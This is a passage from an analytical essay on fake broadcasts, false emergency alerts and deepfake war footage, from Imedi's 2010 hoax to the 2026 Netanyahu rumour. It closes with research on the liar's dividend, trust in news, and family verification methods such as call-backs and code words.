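On 13 March 2010, the Georgian television station Imedi falsely reported that Russian tanks were entering the capital, Tbilisi, and that Georgia's president might be dead. Georgia had fought a war with Russia nineteen months earlier, and Imedi used real footage from it. The report also showed Russia's president speaking, with a Georgian voiceover in which he ordered an attack. A notice at the beginning said the report was a simulation, but the programme started one minute before the usual eight o'clock news. People who switched on at eight missed the notice, and no other appeared until the end.

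Thousands of people rang the emergency services, others hurried to cash machines, and some families near the border prepared to flee. The mobile networks crashed. Although nobody had attacked them, people trying to ring relatives in the supposed war zone could not get through, just as if an adversary had blocked their calls.

The false report also spread through institutions that people might have used to check it. Some army units took up defensive positions, and the Russian news agency Interfax began reporting the invasion. Anyone who saw the soldiers or consulted Interfax would have found what looked like independent confirmation. A government employee countered the report by texting "Not true" to foreign journalists. Imedi broadcast an apology two hours after the report.

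Press reports linked three deaths to the broadcast. One man had a fatal heart attack in front of the television, an older man had a stroke while watching and died some days later, and the mother of a serving soldier died of a heart attack. The link is plausible, but strokes and heart attacks also happen without an alarming broadcast, so it may not have caused all three deaths.

Two days later a recording appeared online in which a man, supposedly Imedi's director, said the president had asked him to leave out the opening notice. The director denied the conversation had taken place and accused Russian agents of splicing it together from other calls. An independent analyst thought the recording was probably authentic, arguing that nobody could preserve a speaker's natural intonation in a fabricated tape. That argument was reasonable in 2010, but it no longer holds because voice cloning can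 reproduce natural intonation.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried the message "Ballistic missile threat inbound to Hawaii. Seek immediate shelter. This is not a drill."

The false alert began when a supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran a surprise drill. The supervisor phoned the officers on duty, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording over the speakerphone. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Preliminary Report* (2018), the recording included the word "exercise" three times but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of believing the attack was real. Other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and understood that it was a drill, but the agency did not require a second officer to confirm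 an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

One misunderstood call therefore put a warning on screens across the state. PreventionWeb's *All-hazards preparedness improvement action plan and report* notes that the national alert system worked as intended, automatically passing the message to mobile phones and to radio and television stations. Someone who saw the alert on a phone and then on television might have thought two sources agreed, but both copies came from the same click.

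Most people did not take shelter immediately. In a survey described in the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents first looked for more information, mainly from major news outlets and social media. Disaster researchers call this behaviour *milling*, in which people look at what others are doing and check with them before they act. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, analysed 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the official correction. One of the four main themes they found was authentication, and one user asked, "Where is news about the ballistic missile inbound to Hawaii?" Journalists have no time to report anything in the first few minutes of an emergency, so missing news, the clue that Habgood-Coote discusses, is then only weak evidence that an alert is false.

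The agency knew about the mistake almost at once and told the governor at 8:09. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending more copies. Hawai'i Free Press' *FCC* (2018), which reproduces the remarks of an FCC lawyer, explains that a cancellation neither removes messages from people's screens nor sends an all-clear. People who rang the agency found its lines jammed. By 8:19 Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, had tweeted that the alert was false, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert*. The agency posted its own denial at 8:20, but the governor did not repeat it until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password.

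Nobody had prepared a correction for the alert system itself. Staff had to choose a category of message, call the federal emergency agency to confirm it, and then write the text, so the correction did not reach phones and televisions until 8:45. By then people also had some independent evidence that the alert was false, because a missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii and there had been no explosion by 8:30.

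The false missile warning damaged trust, though perhaps not very widely. Murthy and colleagues found tweets asking how anyone could believe the next alert. Sarah DeYoung, who led the University of Georgia survey, notes that false alarms generally do not make people ignore later warnings, but her respondents said they would be more likely to trust a tsunami warning than another missile warning.

### Broadcasts that intruders took over

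In the cases so far, the people responsible for the false report legitimately controlled the station or alert system and wanted the deception to end, whereas intruders usually want it to last.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the television station Ukraine 24. They ran a message in the news ticker of its live broadcast and put a deepfake on its website in which President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The station confirmed the break-in, and Zelensky dismissed the video the same day in a recording posted on his own accounts. The fake was poor, with a head that did not match the body and an unusually deep voice. The Ukrainian government had also warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a video. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the warning, the quick reply and the poor quality of the fake each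 helped people recognise it.

On 5 June 2023, radio and television stations in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border carried a fake address in what sounded like President Putin's voice. It announced that Ukrainian troops had crossed the border, declared martial law and general mobilisation, and told residents to move deeper into Russia. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that hackers had broken into the stations and said that Putin had given no such address. Regional authorities called it a deepfake but published no analysis of how it was made. Fourteen months later, Ukrainian troops did cross into Kursk, one of the regions named in the address, and residents who remembered the hoax might have been slower to believe the news.

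In December 2023, viewers in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada found their programmes replaced by an AI-generated newsreader reporting on the war in Gaza. IranWire's *Iranian Fake News* (2024) reports that Microsoft attributed the operation to Cotton Sandstorm, a hacking group run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group had published videos of itself breaking into three streaming services. These matched interruptions reported by viewers and news outlets, so the intrusion is well supported, although Microsoft did not say how many people saw it. The newsreader did not imitate a known journalist. The hackers put a message on screen for viewers in the Emirates, quoted in VOA's *Iranian Hackers Interrupt UAE Broadcasts With Deepfake News*, so they were not trying to pass as the normal service.

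Raw Story's *Iran-backed hackers interrupt UAE, UK and Canadian programming* quotes a viewer who tried to check the broadcast by changing channels and said that every one had the same content. Changing the channel is a good check only if the channels arrive by different routes, and hers all came through one service, even though they belonged to different broadcasters.

The reported interruption of Iranian television in March 2026 is much less certain. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran TV 'hacked' by Trump, Netanyahu*, describes a 36-second clip that appeared online during American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The clip shows a sports channel cutting to President Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, speaking side by side, with Persian subtitles urging Iranians to rise against their government. The Russian state outlet RT posted the clip and marked it as unverified, and Iranian officials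 had not confirmed the scale of any hack. It is also unclear whether AI produced any of the footage. Anyone could fabricate a clip like this without access to a television station, and people outside Iran would have trouble telling it from a recording of a real broadcast. Viewers who were watching the channel at the time could say whether the interruption happened.

### The false World Cup ceremony

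In June 2026 a YouTube channel streamed an AI-generated opening ceremony for the football World Cup that showed elephants on the pitch. It had more than 1.4 million views before YouTube took it down, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake FIFA World Cup Opening Ceremony Deceives Over 1.4 Million Viewers*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The title overstates the evidence, because the views include everyone who opened the stream, and some of those people must have realised from the elephants that it was fake.

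This was flooding, because nobody had seized a channel and the real ceremony was on ordinary television at a time fans could look up. Anyone in doubt could check within seconds. The fake still attracted a larger audience than RTBF's bulletin had, and its makers needed no newsreader or studio.

### Where the corrections came from

The table compares how long a correction took to appear on the channel that carried the false report and how long one took to appear elsewhere, both measured from the start of the report.

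| False report | First correction from elsewhere | First correction on the same channel |
|---|---|---|
| *The War of the Worlds* | Associated Press notice to newspapers, 48 minutes | Announcement in the station break, about 40 minutes |
| Belgian secession | Newspapers answering callers, time unknown | Permanent caption, 33 minutes |
| Invasion of Georgia | Text message to foreign journalists, time unknown | Notice at the end of the programme |
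| Hawaii missile alert | Gabbard's tweet, about 12 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Zelensky surrender | The president's own accounts, same day | Unknown |
| Putin address | Kremlin spokesman and regional authorities, same day | One radio station regained control after about 40 minutes |

In the two wartime fakes, the known corrections came from people and accounts that the hackers did not control. CBS, RTBF and Imedi corrected themselves on air, and many of their viewers and listeners probably learned the truth that way. But people also rang newspapers, opened other websites and looked out of the window without waiting for those corrections. In Hawaii, a politician tweeted that the alert was false 26 minutes before the alert system sent its own correction.

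A correction from outside the channel also has to come from someone who knows more than what was broadcast. The Maplewood police and Interfax didn't help because they had no further information. Zelensky could correct the fake broadcast of his surrender because he knew he hadn't surrendered.

These cases provide little evidence about an adversary who controls every channel, because none of the people behind them also controlled the telephones, the web and the other stations. When people lost one way of checking, such as Georgia's mobile networks or the agency's phone lines in Hawaii, others still worked. The list is also biased because it contains only false reports that somebody exposed. One that was never exposed would appear in the records as ordinary news.

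An adversary who controlled every channel could fake the corrections too. If a real missile were heading for Hawaii, a fake tweet under a familiar politician's name saying that the alert was a mistake could bring people out of their shelters. The people most anxious to confirm the alert might be the first to see it. For the couple, a fake correction to a real gas warning would be just as dangerous as a fake warning, and they would probably be happier to hear it.

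### Why viewers cannot check where a broadcast came from

The broadcasts contained nothing that viewers could check, so they had to look elsewhere. Most televisions and radios accept any signal that arrives on the right frequency in the right format. If two transmitters use the same FM frequency, a radio plays the stronger one. In November 1987, someone in a mask of the television character Max Headroom interrupted two Chicago stations in one evening, apparently by overpowering the microwave links from their studios to their transmitters. The second interruption lasted about 90 seconds, and investigators never identified the culprit.

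Emergency alerts in the United States start out better protected. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* explains that authorised officials send a message through a federal system, which distributes it to broadcasters and phone companies. Officials must sign the message digitally, and stations that receive it over the internet must reject it if the signature is invalid. But televisions and phones display the alert without a signature that their owners could check.

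Stations also pass alerts to each other over the air, using an older method that encodes the type of emergency, the area and the time in bursts of sound. These sounds carry no digital signature, so receiving equipment cannot verify who sent them. In 2014, a syndicated American radio show played a recording of a national alert, and equipment at stations in several states relayed it as if it were real. In 2013, intruders used factory-set passwords to get into alert equipment at a few television stations and announced that the dead were rising from their graves.

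Phone alerts have a similar gap. A mast broadcasts the message to every phone in range, and the phones display it without checking who runs the mast. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and their colleagues built fake masts from commercially available radio equipment. They estimated that four one-watt masts could send a fake presidential alert to 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. An adversary could target one neighbourhood this way without breaking into the alert system or the phone company. Asking people in the next neighbourhood could help expose the fake, because they would not have received it.

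### What signing would change

Signing a television programme would take very little capacity. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, so a station that transmits five megabits a second and signs each second of video would use about 0.01% of its signal for signatures (author's calculation). ATSC 3.0, the newer American television broadcast standard, already provides for signatures on the interactive apps that stations send to televisions and on the data that tells a set where to find each channel. These signatures do not cover the pictures. C2PA's method for live video does cover them, but so far it is meant for online viewing.

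Phone alerts have less room for a signature. An American alert can contain 360 characters, or 315 bytes, and a 64-byte signature would make it about a fifth longer. Even the smallest signature in the main post-quantum standard, at 2,420 bytes, would be nearly eight times as long as the alert (author's calculation). The international standard for earthquake and tsunami warnings once set aside 43 bytes for a signature, too few for an elliptic-curve signature. The engineers never agreed on how phones, particularly those of visitors from abroad, should get the keys to check it.

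Broadcasts are one-way, so a television cannot send the station a challenge, as CallShield does with a caller. It would have to rely on a signed timestamp to detect a replayed warning.

Signing would not have helped in most of these cases. CBS, RTBF and Imedi would have signed their own programmes, and the Hawaiian officer's message came from an authorised terminal. The deepfake of Zelensky was on the station's real website, so a browser check of the address would not have exposed it. Signatures could have exposed the intrusion in the Emirates if the BBC and the other broadcasters had signed their programmes before handing them to the streaming service, and if viewers' equipment had checked the signatures. They might also have exposed the fake Putin speech, if the hackers broke in between the studio and the transmitter.

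Engineers would still have to decide what a television or phone should do with an unsigned emergency warning. If it displays the warning, an intruder can leave out the signature, but if it hides the warning, a county official whose certificate expired last week cannot tell people about a flood. A device could display the warning with a note that its source is unconfirmed, and most people would probably then look for someone else who knew, as people did in Hawaii.

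## Fabricated war footage and genuine videos that were disbelieved

Anyone can post a false bulletin online without breaking into a television station. The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, led to a large amount of fabricated footage. In a clear case of the opposite error, many people insisted that genuine videos a prime minister published of himself during the war were fake.

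### How much of the footage was fabricated

On 4 March Shayan Sardarizadeh, who checks footage for BBC Verify, wrote that more AI-generated images and videos might already have gone viral during the war than in any previous conflict (Eurovision News Spotlight, *AI on the frontlines*). The New York Times identified more than 110 different fakes in the first two weeks of the war, and The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* reports that they reached millions of people. The fakes included explosions in Tel Aviv that had not happened and protests by soldiers who did not exist.

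Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes a study of Community Notes, the explanations that volunteers on X write for posts they consider misleading. More than 5,000 notes written since the start of the war mentioned AI. Over two months, such notes made up only 7% to 8% of the total, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election. Even that share may be too high, because the search terms included "bot" and "bots", which would also match complaints about automated accounts, and because volunteers who blame AI may be wrong about the footage. Older tricks were still common. For example, a widely shared clip of a car accident in Riyadh was presented as the aftermath of a drone attack on the American embassy there.

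Fakes also reached people through professional news organisations. Photo agencies supplied European newsrooms with manipulated pictures, and the largest Dutch news agency, ANP, removed roughly 1,000 photographs related to Iran because it suspected that some were altered with AI, according to DW. *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published AI-generated images that came through a network of Iranian agencies, The Decoder reports. Harris's advice to rely on reputable organisations still makes sense, but readers who followed it could have seen a fake in those publications.

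### News channels without a newsroom

The biggest audience figures are for YouTube channels that mostly covered Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), identified 26 channels in English and Russian with names such as Expert News. AI tools produced their scripts, voices and pictures, and five channels had AI-generated newsreaders behind digital desks. One channel's operators left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions.

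Many of the videos summarised real events but mixed in invented ones, presented in the same style. On 2 January 2026, Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. Viewers who had checked the channel's earlier reports and found them true would have had some reason to believe this one. Nearly identical videos also appeared on channels posing as separate outlets, so anyone looking for a second source might have found another channel run by the same operator.

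The channels had more than 1.8 billion views and nearly two million subscribers, but these figures do not measure the audience for fabricated war news. One channel accounts for more than half of the views. The view total covers each channel's whole history, and some channels are much older than the AI operation, which DFRLab dates to 2025. The total also includes views of true reports, and a view does not show that the viewer believed the video.

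Some of the channels later turned to unrest in Iran and its tensions with the United States. The researchers think the operators were probably testing which subjects attracted the most viewers. The videos carried advertisements, which suggests money was a motive, though it is unclear whether the operators earned any.

Other fakers copy a real broadcaster instead of inventing one. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a fake report imitating WABI-TV, a local station in Maine, circulated. In February 2025 Elon Musk shared a fake clip that carried the logo of E! News, an American entertainment programme, and claimed that the US government's aid agency had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. The Austrian broadcaster ORF found one of its newsreaders in a deepfake advertisement on Facebook. Its journalists uncovered a network that sold bogus medicines around Europe using deepfakes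 of trusted newsreaders from different countries, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Spotlight Review #15*.

If a station is imitated rather than hijacked, it can still contradict the fake, and a viewer could look for the story on its website. But someone who sees a short clip between two others in a feed may not think it worth checking, especially if it shows a familiar newsreader.

### Checking footage from a country that is offline

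Before the war, Iran had a nationwide internet blackout while the government cracked down on protests that had begun in late 2025. Mahsa Aminolahi of the European Broadcasting Union told colleagues how she had verified scenes from an overflowing morgue in Tehran, but the full effect of the crackdown remained unknown.

A communications blackout leaves outsiders with few recordings and hardly anyone they can call to check them. Even if they verify a video of a full morgue, they may not know what was happening in the next city.

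During the war, Planet Labs, which sells satellite images, lengthened its delay for images of the region from four days to two weeks. A false claim that a military base had been destroyed could therefore have circulated for longer before Planet's images could disprove it. But another company, Vantor, released images taken on 2 March, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ used them to identify fresh damage at several sites, including the Natanz nuclear facility.

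After an attack killed at least 168 people at a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, members of the Eurovision network located the school from satellite images and confirmed the area with eyewitness videos. But when the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets published a real photograph of the destruction, people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether it was genuine. Grok wrongly said the picture was old, repeated the mistake for hours and called the news reports a hoax.

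The Iranian embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which Google's watermark detector identified as generated by Google's own AI. The detector worked because nobody had removed the watermark. A fake like this can damage the true story it illustrates, because people who want to deny the attack can point to the fake.

### The prime minister who had to prove he was alive

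A rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died had some plausibility because the war had killed Iran's supreme leader on its first day. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour to 9 March, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. On 11 March Netanyahu missed a meeting of ministers, and someone posted a probably AI-generated video of a man resembling him lying on a mound of rubble.

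On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference since the war began, taking questions from reporters by video link. By the next day people were sharing a still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Extra fingers were a well-known fault of older image generators, so those people concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must be dead. In *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, Tuquero (2026) explains that a trick of the light probably made part of his palm look like another finger. His hands looked normal in the rest of the recording.

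Grok's answer on 13 March supported the rumour. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) quotes it as saying that the hand clearly showed six fingers, "a classic AI artifact". People who were unsure of what they had seen could now cite what looked like a technical opinion.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café on the outskirts of Jerusalem. He said he was "crazy about" coffee, a pun on the Hebrew word for "dead", and held up his hands so viewers could count his fingers. Grok labelled this video a deepfake too and responded that no such event had taken place, as IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* reports. Viewers complained that the coffee did not spill, his pocket seemed to jump and a screen on the counter showed the year 2024.

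Reuters confirmed the place and the date. The interior matched older pictures of the café, which had posted several photographs and videos of the visit that Sunday, according to the agency's report in Al-Monitor (2026).

GetReal Security, a detection company, examined the recording and found no sign of AI. Three teams consulted through WITNESS, a human rights organisation specialising in video, judged it very likely authentic. They thought some of the supposed faults came from the contrast between the cup and his jacket, and others from a phone's portrait mode. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from analysing the videos but established that the screen on the counter showed 2026.

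In another video, posted on 16 March, Netanyahu talked to people outdoors. Sceptics noticed that his ring disappeared in some frames, probably because of compression, and X displayed a Community Note calling the footage fake. Tal Hagin, an analyst who teaches media literacy, told Chowdhury that people started with a conclusion and looked for evidence to fit it. When someone showed them there was no sixth finger, they moved on to the next oddity without reconsidering. On 17 March Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said that President Trump had asked him to make sure the prime minister was okay.

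The words "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six social media platforms between 9 and 17 March. Chowdhury concludes that none of the videos was enough to dispel the rumour, but the count and the angry comments don't measure how many people believed it. The count may include jokes and denials, and people who found the café video convincing had little reason to keep posting about it.

The doubters did have one reasonable argument, which was that a video from an official account is weaker evidence of what a leader is doing if the account has already published synthetic media of him. In the first days of the war, Netanyahu's official account had posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The pictures were real, but the voice was AI-generated.

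### Which evidence could settle the question, and for whom

A digital signature from the prime minister's office would not have helped, because it would only have proved that the office had issued the café video. Hardly anyone disputed that, and the rumour was that the office itself was lying. A camera that signed its recordings might have helped more, if sceptics accepted that it had filmed a real person rather than a screen.

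Of the two things Reuters checked, the café's own pictures were the stronger evidence. They came from someone other than the prime minister's office, so to fake the visit, the office would have needed the café's cooperation and the silence of everyone who was supposed to have been there. Reuters also compared the beams and shelves with a video that a design company had posted in September 2025. Anyone could repeat that comparison, but a forger could have copied the interior from the same video.

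People who met Netanyahu that day needed no further proof that he was alive. Huckabee could settle the question for President Trump, who trusted him and had sent him to check. Everyone else saw Huckabee on a screen. Viewers who trusted the American government could take his word, but those who thought the two governments were hiding Netanyahu's death would see the visit as part of the plot.

Most people had not checked in person that Netanyahu was alive, and their best evidence was probably the number of people who would have had to help hide his death. Opposition politicians, journalists and hospital staff would all have had reasons to reveal it. Their silence was stronger evidence than another video from his office would have been, though it would have been much weaker in a country where the government had cut off the internet.

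A genuine video can also fail as proof of life because it is too old. After rumours that the first strikes had killed Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former president of Iran, people shared footage of him at a burial as evidence that he was alive. The footage did show Ahmadinejad, but Factnameh's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* reports that it was weeks old, so it could not prove that he had survived.

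Netanyahu could keep producing evidence because he was alive and had a large audience, but victims of a war crime often can't do the same. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers what could happen if a commander at the International Criminal Court responded to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone had cloned his voice. The claim might help him even if the judges rejected it, presumably because the prosecution would have to spend time answering it. Sam Gregory, who leads WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have experts confirm that footage is real before anyone challenges it.

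### Whether it pays to cry "fake"

Three political scientists, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend. In five studies between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults real scandals over offensive or embarrassing remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the story as fake and either appealed to general uncertainty about what is true or blamed political opponents.

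Two of the studies, with 2,503 and 4,432 people, compared written reports with videos of the same remarks. The table shows how much more each reply raised support for the politician than saying nothing did. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium effect.

| Reply | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
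|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 study, about 44% of people who read only the report said they would not support the politician. Among people who also read a reply falsely calling it misinformation, 32% to 34% said this. The replies reduced opposition among people from both the politician's own party and the other party.

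It is less clear that the replies worked by changing what people believed. The earlier studies found little change in belief, but in the fifth, which had 2,838 people and a clearer question, the share who thought the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Another study found that claiming fakery earned more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of the dividend may therefore be the benefit that politicians got from denying things long before deepfakes.

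The weak results for video are reassuring, but they date from before good video generators were widely available. In a newer study, *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) note that about half of the earlier videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, which may have made them harder to deny. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Viewers then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake.

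People who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. But the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot show how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. Apologizing for being drunk at work might well lower anyone's opinion of a politician. The belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (author's calculation from the paper's figures).

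Even after reading an apology in which the politician supposedly admitted everything, viewers of one of the clips gave it an average of 4.1 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". This fits Rini's fear that recordings will no longer settle arguments, although the evidence comes from only 182 people, most of them students.

### What warnings do

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested public warnings about deepfakes in two survey experiments. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos but did not make them better at recognising fake ones.

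A later experiment with written news and pictures had a similar result. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of 897 Canadian adults short videos explaining what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can do. Those who saw the videos called more of the news false but were no better at telling true news from false. The videos resembled the warnings that news organisations publish and did not explain how to spot a fake.

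More specific advice may avoid this harm. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about particular visual faults helped people detect AI-generated images without making them more suspicious of real ones. The paper suggests that some earlier training increased suspicion because it showed people only fakes. The tips become outdated as generators improve, but people keep looking for the old faults, as they did with Netanyahu's fingers.

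The largest experiment measured what people did afterwards as well as what they said. In February and March 2025, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* gave 17,199 of its users one of two quizzes, which asked them either to pick out AI-generated pictures or to say where real pictures had been taken. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports that people answered correctly 28% of the time in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the other.

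The AI quiz made people more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in every outlet the survey asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by about 0.05 on average. Yet they visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues argue that if all news becomes less reliable but one newspaper's reliability falls more slowly than the rest, readers may need that newspaper more even though they trust it less.

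Nearly all of these readers were already subscribers, and the extra visits came from the heaviest readers. People who trust no newspaper might give up on news altogether after taking the same quiz. The extra attention is also warranted only if the newspaper is reliable, and a year later it was one of the German outlets that published AI-generated pictures from Iran.

### Trust in news

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories each year. In 2026, 37% said they trusted the news, down from 40% in 2025 and the lowest figure in ten years. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 countries and territories, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

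The survey cannot show that synthetic media caused the fall. iMEdD Lab reports that 62% of participants were concerned about fake news. It also reports that the institute thinks general worries about the information environment are a more likely explanation than loss of trust in particular outlets. Distrust of political and social institutions also seems to contribute. The main question is about news as a whole, so it does not measure whether people trust video less than they used to.

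Overall trust in news fell to 28% in the Philippines, one of the sharpest declines. But individual news organisations still scored between the high 50s and mid-60s, and most scores had moved by no more than about three points in a year, according to VERA Files' *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*. The share of Filipinos concerned about what is real and fake online also barely changed, from 67% in 2025 to 66% in 2026. People there seem to have become more suspicious of "the news" while still trusting the outlets they know. The couple might feel the same way, which would be sensible as long as those outlets could reach them.

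### Whether alarm does more harm than the fakes

Some researchers argue that fear of AI-generated misinformation is overblown. Tulin and colleagues cite work suggesting that false news is a small part of what people see online and that AI is unlikely to change this much. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative American sample that invented scandals had happened, but that written headlines and audio were equally convincing. If fakes are rare and no more persuasive than a false headline, a warning that makes people reject true reports could easily do more harm than good.

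The experiments on vague warnings support this view, and the Netanyahu case partly supports it. The people who rejected the café video had learned that AI makes mistakes with hands, and they wrongly concluded that the video was fake. But the rumour also drew on fabricated evidence, including the man on the rubble and an invented post from the prime minister's office that said staff were trying to contact him. Grok then confidently gave wrong answers. Less public alarm about deepfakes would not have removed the fabrications or Grok's errors.

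The cases so far may also understate the danger. Journalists could count only the fakes they recognised. The research WashU describes looked at fakes that are now several years old, and even if a fake video is no worse than a false headline, the danger is greater if AI lets one person produce thousands of convincing ones. In the war with Iran, nobody controlled all the channels of communication. The café could publish its posts, Reuters could reach them, and an ambassador could visit the prime minister. If someone had controlled all those channels, people outside the café could not have relied on any reports of these events.

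The two views mostly concern different situations. When real sources still reach people, the evidence favours fewer general warnings and more help in finding those sources. There is much less evidence about what helps when a network has been seized and trusting a familiar outlet could be a mistake. Ukraine's 2022 warning about a fake surrender video was far more specific than telling people that any video might be false. A specific warning might raise less suspicion of everything else, but none of these experiments tested one.

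## What an ordinary household could still verify

Before an emergency, the couple and their daughter can agree on ways to check a message that do not depend on recognising a voice or trusting a broadcaster. Police forces, banks and consumer agencies recommend several, nearly always to protect against ordinary phone scammers. A few also work against an adversary who controls the phone lines, but others fail without any visible sign.

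### Ringing back

Calling a relative's usual number exposes an ordinary phone scammer, as the FTC recommends in *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*. If the relative doesn't answer, the FTC suggests calling another family member or a friend. Calling other people helped Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that she had heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing before a man demanded a ransom. While DeStefano kept him talking, people near her made calls and found that the girl was safe with her father.

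The number used to call back has to come from a source the caller has not influenced. The FBI has warned of scammers who pose as its staff and build copies of its complaints website, so a number from a web search may lead back to the scammer. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO has produced a flyer of key phone numbers to keep beside the phone (ABN AMRO, *Coffee with mayo and onions*). If a relative writes from a new number or app, the FBI recommends confirming the change through a number or app the family already knows is genuine (*Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, 2025).

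In *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, Xavier (2025) argues for checking through a separate channel because an attacker would then have to take over two channels at once. He does not test this, and it holds only if the channels are separate. A text message, a WhatsApp call and an email may all reach the couple through one phone and one company's lines. Ringing back also fails if the attacker controls the network.

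### Code words against a scammer

A family code word is a secret word or phrase that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when a call seems suspicious. The FBI recommended one in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) and repeated the advice a year later. In Britain, the police's fraud reporting service, Report Fraud, recommends a "safe phrase" in *Vishing*, and Police Scotland's *Voice cloning scams* suggests that families consider code words for real emergencies.

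A voice clone can copy how a daughter sounds, but it doesn't reveal the family's secret phrase, so a scammer would have to guess or steal it. The bank ABN AMRO gives the example "coffee with mayo and onions", which would be hard to guess but is no longer safe to use because the bank has published it. Stay Safe Online, an American campaign, advises against using birthdays or pet names and against sharing the phrase online.

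The FTC advises asking a question that only the real person could answer, such as what kind of dog they have, though pictures of the dog posted online would give that answer away. The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* suggests asking for exact details of a shared memory and never prompting the caller, as a mother does when she supplies the name by asking, "Emma, is that you?"

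A caller who cannot give the phrase may still be a real relative, because frightened people forget things. Suppose a family receives 990 real calls and ten fakes, asks for the phrase every time, and one real caller in 20 forgets it. About 50 real callers and ten scammers would fail, so five out of six failures would be genuine relatives (author's calculation). ABN AMRO is therefore too confident when it says people will know that a caller who fails is a scammer. Report Fraud tells people to hang up immediately on such a caller, but WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, gives the better advice to end the call and ring the person back.

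The case for code words rests on reasoning, not testing. People who received calls in a cloned voice in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* proposed them as a defence, but that doesn't show whether a parent would remember to ask for the code word in a crisis, or whether a daughter would remember it.

Surveys suggest that most families have not agreed on a safe word. CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) reports that 74% of 1,988 Australians thought they should have one and 20% did. In New Zealand, 7% had one, according to BNZ's *AI scam fears drive shift in New Zealanders’ online behaviour* (2025). ABN AMRO surveyed more than 1,000 Dutch people who help someone else with online banking, and one in six had agreed on a family password with that person.

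The security company Malwarebytes (2026) surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Its press release gives the share with a family code word as 13%, but its report page gives 18%. Banks and security companies ran all these surveys and have an interest in publicising the threat. The figures are also self-reported, and some people who say they have a code word may no longer remember it.

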